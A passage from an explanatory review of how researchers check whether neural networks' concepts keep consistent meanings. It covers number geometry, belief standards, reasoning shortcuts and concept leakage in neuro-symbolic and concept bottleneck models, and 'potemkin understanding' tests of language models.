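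But their arrangement hardly changed. When the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled the arrangement from one task to fit that from another, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010 across the models. It rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels. In Qwen2.5-Math, the correlations between tasks after the best linear mapping were typically 0.80 to 0.90, though lower for sentences about odd or prime numbers. The shuffled comparison is probably stronger evidence than these correlations, because a flexible mapping can find some agreement by chance among so few numbers.

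The 3 in "3 apples" and the three that comes after two are different concepts by the location standard but the same concept by the relations standard. Reasoning depends on whether later layers can convert one into the other. If they can't, the concept is fragmented, however well the two arrangements match.

The relations standard also has a gap. If the second set of points in the toy example ran backwards, with 1 at (0, 3) and 3 at (0, 1), all the distances would still match, so we couldn't use them to distinguish 1 from 3. We could if the points were unevenly spaced.

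### Four requirements for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, work out what to demand of one particular kind of representation. They ask what it would take for a language model to have something like beliefs. What they look for is an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in determining its output. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

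- **Accuracy.** The beliefs that an auditor reads off should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The beliefs should be consistent with one another and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Rephrasing a sentence should not change the belief.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the tag should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
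- **Use.** The model should rely on the tag, so that its answers get worse if a researcher switches the tag from true to false.

Accuracy compares the tag with the world, and use compares it with the model's output. Coherence and uniformity compare occurrences of the tag with each other, so they are the two that concern consistent meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein note that neither has a counterpart in Jacqueline Harding's earlier criteria for representations of grammatical properties, which cover information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

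Suppose that high values along some direction mean "true" in sentences about cities and "false" in sentences about plants. An auditor who trained a separate probe for each subject would find both probes accurate. The model might also use the direction in both subjects and have coherent beliefs within each. Only a comparison across subjects would reveal the flip, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as a failure to encode truth the same way. If a later step treated high values as "true" everywhere, it would make errors when combining a claim about a city with one about a plant.

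Coherence checks reveal shifts in meaning between phrasings. A model should give the same truth tag to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". An auditor can check for coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not tag both "even" and "odd" as true.

Meeting both requirements would not settle what the tag means, since a tag for what most Westerners believe, rather than for truth, could also be fairly coherent and uniform. Early tests on truth gave weak evidence of a lack of uniformity, but a lack of uniformity would not prove that a model equivocates. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes the representation useful to the people studying the model. If a direction flips between subjects but later layers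 adjust for the subject when they use it, the flip causes errors in the probe but not in the model's reasoning.

### Whether features undermine holism

Taken to its limit, the relations standard becomes holism, the view that a representation has meaning only within the whole system. An old objection to holism is that if the meaning of each word depends on its relations to all the others, changing one word changes every meaning, and two people with slightly different vocabularies never mean the same thing by anything. An auditor would have a similar problem, since any further training would replace all of a network's concepts at once.

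Grindrod and colleagues reply that changes in words' absolute positions don't matter as long as their relative distances stay the same. They built small language models from growing bodies of text and argue that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it. On this view, sameness of meaning comes in degrees, and a small change in the system need not alter meanings much.

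Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes and then criticises a rival view that sparse autoencoders seem to support. If an activation is a sum of features, perhaps the meaning of "king" is also a sum of features, such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. It would then depend on these features and not on how close "king" lies to "queen" or "prince". On this view, an auditor could check whether a concept had kept its meaning by comparing lists of features.

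Autoencoders rebuild activations by adding features together, and one argument concludes from this that the features must be parts of whatever the activations represent. Grindrod answers with an analogy. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips and find that many words share a strip. They could rebuild every word perfectly from the strips, but the strips would reveal nothing about what the words mean.

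The features that autoencoders find also make poor building blocks of meaning. Grindrod looks at the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes growing grim about the mouth. In a small model, only four features respond noticeably to the word: one for forms of "grow", one for "-ing" endings, one for words connected with the first person and the passage of time, and one for verbs to do with the body. The feature for "grow" already supplies the core of the meaning, so the others add little.

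Larger dictionaries may make this worse. A small one might contain *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, while a large one has combinations such as *red circle* and *blue square*, because training favours using few features at a time. For the same reason, training can produce a feature for women's names other than "Lily". An auditor who assumed that this feature reflected the model's own concepts might decide that the model had split up the concept of a woman's name, when the split came from the autoencoder.

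Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, so holism still holds, provided that the features are countable. This condition is a problem because there is always a third direction between any two, so the network could have infinitely many members. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. This reply relies on intuition, and even if it is right, the argument only rules out a rival to holism without showing that holism is true. Similar concepts may lie close together because of what each one already means, which would make the distances evidence of meaning but not its source. An auditor can use the distances as evidence in either case.

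### Stability across contexts

After their number study, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) applied the relations standard to a much wider vocabulary in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, published in July. They argue that the relations among a concept's representations in different contexts, rather than one fixed direction, keep the concept stable. They used 23 language models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, none of which had been further trained to act as an assistant.

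One study recorded the activation for each of about 1,000 English words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that drew attention to features such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Subtracting the neutral activation from each of the others shows how far and in which direction the context moved the concept.

Context moved different concepts in different ways. The leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation, whereas a single direction would account for most of it if every concept moved in the same way. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These effects were modest but appeared in all four models examined for them.

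The researchers then compared models with each other. Most pairs scored above 0.7 at matching depths, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well their internal relations agree. The researchers also used one model to predict movements in another. For each held-out word, they found the words that moved most like it in Qwen2.5-7B, then averaged those words' movements in a Llama, Mistral or Gemma model. These predictions clearly beat ones based on shuffled similarities.

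This is good evidence against requiring a concept to keep one exact position. It is weaker evidence that concepts keep their meaning, because the agreement is mostly between models, while an auditor needs agreement between contexts within one model. Two models could match closely because both fail to distinguish weight from mass in the same way. Hu and colleagues also didn't test whether the models could reason correctly with the concepts.

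### Ambiguity as a quantity

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, puts a number on how well relations settle what a representation stands for. The work is about consciousness, but the measure applies more widely. It defines ambiguity as the conditional entropy

*H*(*I* | *R*)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation *I* once one knows the representation *R*. With ten equally likely interpretations it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one interpretation is possible, it is zero.

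Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. Lässig then shuffled these neurons and tried to work out from the connection weights alone which digit each one stood for. To do this, Lässig calculated how similar each neuron's incoming weights were to every other neuron's, and then searched all 3,628,800 possible orderings for the one that best matched the average pattern of five reference networks.

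In ten test networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, this method identified every digit correctly. It identified 38 percent in networks with standard training and 10 percent, the chance level, in untrained networks. An accuracy of 38 percent guarantees only that at most about 2.9 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty remain. Yet the two kinds of trained network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so a network's accuracy at that task is weak evidence of how well its relations fix its meanings.

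The result depends on the layer. Lässig also trained a decoder to estimate how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. The decoder accounted for 84 percent of the variation with standard training, but only 70 percent with dropout.

The decoder is given the type of network and the possible interpretations, so Lässig actually measures *H*(*I* | *R*, *C*), where *C* is this context. Each output neuron has exactly one digit as its correct interpretation, so the measure can't identify a neuron with two meanings. It also uses fixed weights, one layer at a time, rather than activity. It can therefore show that a neuron's place in the network identifies a digit, but not whether a representation changes its meaning between steps of an inference.

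### Starting from the inference

Someone who compares carts only on Earth can use one concept for both weight and mass, because the heavier of two carts is also harder to get rolling. That concept fails when one of the carts is on the Moon. An auditor can ignore the distinction when checking whether a network ranks carts correctly on Earth, but not when checking whether it can plan a Moon base.

What counts as the same meaning should therefore depend on the inference the concept has to support. If a network compares quantities from two tasks, the relations among the quantities need to match and later layers need to convert between the two representations, but the representations can be in different locations. If a safety monitor reads one fixed direction in every context, location matters a great deal. If a conclusion depends on two premises being about the same individual, matching relations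 are not enough, because two identical teddy bears would have almost the same relations to everything else. The auditor then has to find out which bear triggered each representation and whether the next step treats the two as one.

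## Checking systems built from named concepts

In some systems an auditor doesn't have to search for the concepts, because the designers named them in advance. A neuro-symbolic model uses a neural network to predict named concepts from an input such as a photograph, then applies written rules to those concepts. A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts first, but hands their values to a simple classifier, which learns from examples how to turn them into an answer. (Concept vectors that researchers find in a network after training are a different case, since there the names come last.)

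In both designs, the designers choose each concept's name, but training determines what turns the concept on. The names can therefore make a system look easier to audit than it is. A driving system could report that it stopped because the concept "red light" was on, even if something other than a red light had turned it on. Labelling concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, so most neuro-symbolic models learn from correct final answers alone, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Such training does not favour the intended concepts over others that produce the same answers.

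### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and may otherwise go. Suppose its network turns on "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never turns on "pedestrian". The car always makes the right decision, but when it stops for a pedestrian, the explanation from its concepts is that the light was red. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system reaches correct final answers using concepts with unintended meanings.

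For a formal definition, let *g* be the true state of a scene, meaning which of the named concepts are really present, and let β(*g*) be the decision that the rules give for that state. Let α(*g*) be the state that the network reports when the true state is *g*. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it misreports at least one state and yet

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every state *g* in the training data. This assumes that each scene has one true state and each state leads to one decision. It covers deterministic shortcuts, where the network always reports the same thing for the same true state. A network can also hedge between several shortcuts by giving probabilities.

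The car has two concepts and therefore four states: a clear road, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. A mapping can send each state to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 mappings, most of which produce wrong decisions. Only a clear road permits the car to go, so the network has to report a clear road as clear. It can report each of the three stopping states as any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings preserve every correct decision. One of these is the intended mapping and the other 26 are shortcuts. Here are three of the shortcuts next to the intended mapping:

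| True state | Intended | Conflated | Swapped | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | pedestrian |
| Red light only | red light | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | both | red light | both | pedestrian |

The conflated network reports all three stopping states identically, and 21 of the 27 mappings merge at least two states. In the swapped network, each concept has one consistent meaning and only the names are wrong. It is the only one of the 26 shortcuts that exchanging the names would repair. In the erratic network, "red light" responds to red lights only when nobody is in the road, so its meaning depends on the context.

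The number of mappings grows very quickly with the number of states. Marconato and colleagues note that *M* states leading to the same decision multiply the count by *M* to the power *M*. Ten such states would give ten billion mappings.

The count falls sharply if the network must compute each concept from its own evidence, say "pedestrian" from the part of the image that shows the road and "red light" from the part that shows the signal. Each concept can then only follow its evidence, reverse it, stay on or stay off, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In a scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, both concepts must be off. "Pedestrian" must then come on in a scene with only a pedestrian, and "red light" in a scene with only a red light, which leaves only the intended mapping.

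This argument holds only if the training data includes all the relevant scenes. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, a pedestrian concept that never activated would fit the data as well as a correct one.

### When the rules change

Designers may want to reuse the car's network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The decision to stop then depends only on the pedestrian concept. When a pedestrian is present, the network with conflated concepts outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

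Its reasoning has the same fault as the feather argument, because "pedestrian" has different meanings in the two premises. The word has its ordinary meaning in the rule that the ambulance may go if there is no pedestrian, but in the report that there is no pedestrian, it means whatever the network learned.

The new rule excludes most of the shortcuts. To pass it, a network must report a pedestrian exactly when there is one. That leaves one possible report for a red light without a pedestrian and two for each of the two states with a pedestrian, so 4 of the 27 mappings remain. One is the intended mapping. The other three, including the erratic one, get pedestrians right but can be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present. A further rule that depended only on red lights would eliminate them.

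### Four conditions behind shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, traced shortcuts to four conditions: the knowledge in the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the network. Their analysis leads to a formula for the number of deterministic shortcuts:

Σ 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for all *g* in the data] − 1

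The sum runs over every mapping α that the network could learn. The bracket equals 1 for a mapping that gets all the training decisions right and 0 for any other. The final subtraction excludes the intended mapping from the count.

The knowledge fixes β. A rule that gave a different answer for each of the car's four states would allow no shortcuts. One-way rules can be especially weak. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network that never reports pedestrians never breaks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

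The data determine how many states the mapping has to get right. Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The system must read 5 correctly to get the first of these right, and it must then read 3 correctly to get the second right. The original two examples then determine 4 and 2.

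If the training objective rewards something besides correct decisions, some mappings that preserve those decisions will no longer score well. The architecture limits which mappings the network can learn, as in the case of separate evidence.

The formula needs only the rules, the data and some assumptions about the architecture, so an auditor can look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) do this in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In one of their examples, four outputs must stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, and fixing the value of any one output still leaves two.

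Takemura and colleagues' algorithm checks whether the rules permit only the intended assignment, and adds rules if they don't. Checking that no two values can be swapped isn't enough, because some rules prevent every such swap but still allow three or more values to rotate. Takemura and colleagues also prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. For larger tasks, the existing tool countrss estimates the number of shortcuts, though it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

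### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training scenes and penalise the network for getting them wrong. In the car example, labels for scenes with only a pedestrian cut the 27 mappings to 9, and labels for all three stopping states leave only one. But the number of states doubles with each added concept, so 21 concepts could in principle have about two million states.

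Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, a system that applies probabilistic logic to a network's concepts, on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. They used F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100. Without concept labels, the system scored 71.4 for its driving decisions and 39.4 for its concepts. With labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the decision score fell to 68.2. The labels themselves were poor for some concepts, particularly those needed for left turns.

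Training on more tasks helps in the same way as adding the ambulance rule. Marconato and colleagues gave three systems pairs of handwritten digits to add, to multiply, or both. With addition alone, the concept scores were all close to zero. With multiplication alone they ranged from 37.6 to 78.1, and with both tasks they were at least 98.3. The improvement required only a second set of answers, but somebody has to find a suitable task. Asking which digit is larger, for example, can leave shortcuts in place.

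Reconstruction requires the network to keep enough information to rebuild its input. This makes the network less likely to merge states. In the car example, reconstruction would leave only the six mappings that keep all four states apart, including the swapped mapping, which loses no information. Reconstruction also requires an additional network to rebuild the input, and a street scene is much harder to rebuild than a handwritten digit.

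Separate processing had the most striking effect in the 2023 experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 networks of each of three kinds to add two digits, using every possible pair, until they were nearly perfect. Depending on the kind, between 82.9 and 100 percent of the networks learned a shortcut. None did when they had to process each digit separately. But designers must be able to isolate each object, which in driving scenes requires bounding boxes or another vision system that makes mistakes.

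It can also fail when the data are incomplete. In a harder version of the task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the digits in each pair were both even or both odd. A system could then read even digits as odd ones and the reverse, because, for example, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both 12. All the systems processed the digits separately. Besides DeepProbLog, they included Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules during training, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. One of the remedies was an entropy penalty, which pushes a network to use all its concept values about equally often. The concept scores were:

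| Remedy added | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

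No single remedy was enough for any of the systems, and the best combination differed from system to system. Semantic Loss scored highest on sums, always above 99, but its concept score never exceeded 61.5. Someone who judged the systems only by their answers would probably have picked the one whose concepts were hardest to repair. Some remedies also made the answers worse. In Logic Tensor Networks, using reconstruction alone lowered the score for sums from 98.1 to 76.3.

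Uncertainty estimates can show which concepts to distrust, though they don't remove shortcuts. The bears method trains several networks, encourages them to learn different concepts that fit the same answers, and averages their predictions. If the collection contained all 27 of the car's mappings in equal numbers, its networks would all agree on a clear road. For a scene with only a pedestrian, two thirds of them would report a pedestrian and two thirds would report a red light, so the user could see that neither concept is reliable.

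A single network that gives an independent probability for each concept can't represent this. If both probabilities were two thirds, there would be a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance that neither concept was present, even though the car must stop under all 27 mappings. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough for bears in practice, and that its estimates help people choose which concepts to label. Its main drawback is that it requires training several networks. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains only one and does about as well or better.

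### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models usually learn from concept labels as well as final answers, so their concepts should match their names better. But they also learn how to get from concepts to answers, and they can learn this step incorrectly even if the concepts are right. Suppose a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could recognise every digit and still learn that a sum is odd only when the first digit is odd and the second is even. Marconato and colleagues use the term *joint reasoning shortcuts* for cases where the concepts, the learned rule or both are wrong, and concept labels alone don't prevent these shortcuts.

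A concept can also be accurate and carry more information than its name suggests. Many of these models give each concept a value between 0 and 1 and count it as present above 0.5. Suppose the car's pedestrian concept has the value 0.1 on a clear road, 0.4 at a red light with nobody in the road, and 0.9 when there is a pedestrian. All of these values are on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept is 100 percent accurate. But a classifier could ignore the "red light" concept and make every decision from this one number, by stopping whenever it exceeds 0.25. When a concept's value carries extra information that the classifier uses, this is called concept leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

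Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a concept's predicted value *ĉ* with its true value *c*. Their concepts-task leakage score is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *y* is the correct answer, *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about it, and *I* is the amount by which knowing the concept's value reduces that uncertainty. If the car's four states are equally common, the uncertainty about whether to stop is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is really a pedestrian removes 0.31 bits of it. The leaky value removes all of it, so the score is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.62. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures whether the predicted values of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true values do.

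Their experiments show that high accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Two models trained on images of three-dimensional shapes both scored 100 percent for concepts and for final answers. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, which shouldn't have reduced accuracy. One model did as well as a classifier trained on true values from the start, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower because it relied on information that the true values don't contain.

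Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with this loss at 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was weakest for images of skin lesions, one of the two real-world datasets. The comparison is somewhat limited because, as Parisini and colleagues note, a model can leak and still do well when given true values.

The scores also depend on estimates of information, which are harder to make when each concept is represented by many numbers. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* avoids estimating information by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and counting any advantage of the second as leakage.

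A low score can also mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information hidden in those concepts.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the classifier is a simple way to stop leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, known as hard concept bottleneck models. They lose accuracy whenever the named concepts are not enough to determine the answer. Parisini and colleagues found that removing concepts from the training data increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, presumably because the models encoded the missing information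 in the remaining concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. One experiment compared two models that identified birds, with only 22 named concepts each. The model without leakage was right 47.6 percent of the time. The other, which also used 500 unnamed values, was right 73.3 percent of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as accurately as the first. This second model had been trained with a penalty for wrong answers when it was given the true concept values.

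The second model also seemed to use the named concepts normally. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's classifier. The two lists shared 4.31 entries on average, about as many as the lists of two non-leaky models trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

This is fairly good evidence that a model can use unnamed information without changing what its named concepts stand for, if it stores the two separately. The model also improved when it received correct concept values, but this is weaker evidence because its training rewarded that improvement. Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers and often receive correct values during training. On two of five datasets, these models learned to put more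 information about the answer into the version of a concept that a correct value would select, so they could do well on the test without relying much on the concept itself.

How an auditor judges the model depends largely on whether its explanation has to be complete. The 22 concepts can explain part of the bird model's answer, but the gain of 26 percentage points came from something other than those concepts. An incomplete explanation may be acceptable for identifying birds. It would be harder to accept in a medical system whose "tumour grade" also carried hidden information about whether the cancer had spread, because a doctor who corrected the grade could change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

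### Checks an auditor can run

A natural first check is to measure concept accuracy on labelled data, but the result depends on which examples are used. If 2 percent of scenes contain a pedestrian, a network that never detects one is still 98 percent accurate on that concept. F1 scores or a balanced sample would expose this failure. The sample also needs scenes where each concept appears without the others. If every labelled scene had either both a pedestrian and a red light or neither, the network with those two concepts swapped would get a perfect score.

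The auditor can check for confusion between concepts by making a table with a row for each true state and a column for each reported state. A correct network has entries only on the diagonal. For the conflated network, all three stopping states fall in the same column. Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern on the real driving scenes. For certain driving decisions, DeepProbLog without concept labels reported a single state whatever the true one was.

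Concept collapse, a summary measure, is the share of possible states that a network never reports. It is 0.5 for the conflated network, which reports only two of the four states, but 0 for the swapped network, so it can't replace the table. For a concept bottleneck model, the auditor also needs a leakage score, because 0.1 and 0.4 count as the same report in the table.

Without concept labels, the auditor can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. Disagreement on the training scenes shows that the task allows shortcuts. Agreement is less informative, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

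Testing the system under a changed rule requires only the correct decisions for that rule. The ambulance rule catches 23 of the car's 26 shortcuts. The shortcuts would also make convenient planted faults for measuring how often a check fails. Rules that depend on one concept at a time are the most useful, because a correct decision can't then mask an error in another concept. With a concept bottleneck model, the auditor should write the new rule by hand and apply it to rounded concept values, because a new classifier trained on the raw values could rely on the same leak as the old one.

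The auditor can also keep the original classifier and give it the true concept values. If a standard concept bottleneck model then performs worse, Parisini and colleagues consider this firm evidence of leakage, but they warn that a model may leak even if its performance doesn't drop.

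## Checking by asking for definitions, examples and judgements

Most language models have no layer of named concepts to inspect. The easiest way to check one is to ask it to define a concept, apply it, produce an example and then judge that example, which requires no access to the network's internals. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme. It explained the scheme correctly but then failed to produce rhymes that fitted it, and when asked about its own words, it answered that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real places.

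### Keystone questions

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

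Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of strings such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those strings also agrees with it on all the others.

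Suppose people could misunderstand haiku in only two ways, by believing in the 5-8-5 pattern or by accepting any poem with three lines. The table shows which poems each interpretation accepts, along with the answers of an imaginary language model:

| Syllables | Correct | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4-4-4 | no | no | yes | yes |

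A person who rejects the 5-8-5 poem can't have either misunderstanding, so this one poem is enough to be a keystone. The model also rejects it but accepts the 4-4-4 poem. The 4-4-4 poem is a potemkin, a string that the model misinterprets despite answering the keystone correctly. A keystone written for people is guaranteed to work for models only if models have no misunderstandings of their own.

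A weakness of the definition is that *f* records every answer, including slips. Someone who understands haiku perfectly but once miscounts a syllable also has an interpretation that differs from *f*\*. Taken literally, the definition implies that people have potemkins too. The framework lacks a way to tell slips from misunderstandings in either people or models.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told the model to assume that they were, scan from left to right, and change its answer if it found a counterexample. This helped with short and moderately long sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. It seems more natural to say that the model can't carry out the procedure reliably than that its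 concept of "all" changes with the length of the list.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from three domains: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model's definition was correct, the researchers also scored how well it used the concept to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing.

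These figures use different scales. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets half of them wrong. The researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 the chance level, so 0.55 corresponds to about 28 percent wrong answers. The figures for generating and editing are ordinary failure rates of 40 percent. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret. It then halves all three figures, which understates the failure rates for generating and editing.

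The reply's other objections are better. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the researchers never gave the same tasks to people. The researchers do present some mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but hand-picked examples don't show how often people would fail. The researchers also tried a more demanding keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

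The results by domain suggest that task difficulty explains a good part of the failures. In game theory, a model might have to write a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in this domain but misclassified only 18 and 27 percent of the examples. With psychological biases, by contrast, models failed at most 27 percent of the generation tasks but misclassified 31 to 41 percent of the examples, which were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists, and a model could disagree with it without misunderstanding the bias.

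### Models that reject their own examples

Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is wrong but can apply that belief consistently. To test whether models are also inconsistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own output and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance level. The researchers report a range of 0.02 to 0.64, though the lowest overall score in their table is 0.03, for o3-mini. GPT-4o had the highest score, contradicting itself 32 percent of the time. The average score was 0.22, which is a disagreement rate of 11 percent.

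They conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Some models may, but the test can't separate this from several duller explanations.

A model may be bad at producing examples. If it tries to write a slant rhyme, fails, and later correctly rejects the result, it may have applied the same concept both times. The incoherence test has no independent labels, so it can't show whether the production or the judgement was wrong. Producing and judging seem to be partly separate skills. *UQ* (2025), which tested models on unsolved questions, found that models that are better at answering are not necessarily better at judging answers. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

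A habit of answering "yes" would also produce incoherence. Suppose a model writes five instances and five non-instances of a concept, then answers "yes" when asked whether each item is an instance. Its answers contradict its own labels on the five non-instances, giving a disagreement rate of 50 percent and a score of 1, even though all ten items are correct. An auditor should therefore report disagreement rates for instances and non-instances separately.

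The wording of the prompts matters too. In another test, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write and answer related ones. The same model then graded its answers, along with versions into which it had tried to insert a subtle error. Under the grading prompt, an answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also completely correct, which was stricter than the question required. Models deviated from the expected grade about 31 percent of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. This is a lower bound on errors of any kind, including failures to insert the subtle error. The researchers, however, call it a lower bound on potemkins, because a grader may also approve wrong answers.

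The two tests also rank some models in different orders. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower incoherence score than DeepSeek-V3 (0.04 against 0.13) but did worse on the grading test (0.50 against 0.38). The same was true of o1-mini and GPT-4o. If both tests measured how consistent a model's concepts are, they should rank these models in the same order.

### Results from 2026

The models in the 2025 study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a wider set of tests, covering 491 concepts, on ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their scale runs from 0 for chance to 1 for full agreement, the reverse of the 2025 scale. Models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. On the 2025 scale, these scores would be 0.11 and 0.33, which average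 0.22, the same as the 2025 average. The concepts and models differ too much between the studies to conclude that nothing improved, but the problem clearly remains.

Scores on these two tests varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.91, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44. Mistral Large's uneven scores could come from a bias towards one answer, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated a bias towards "yes" from inconsistency.

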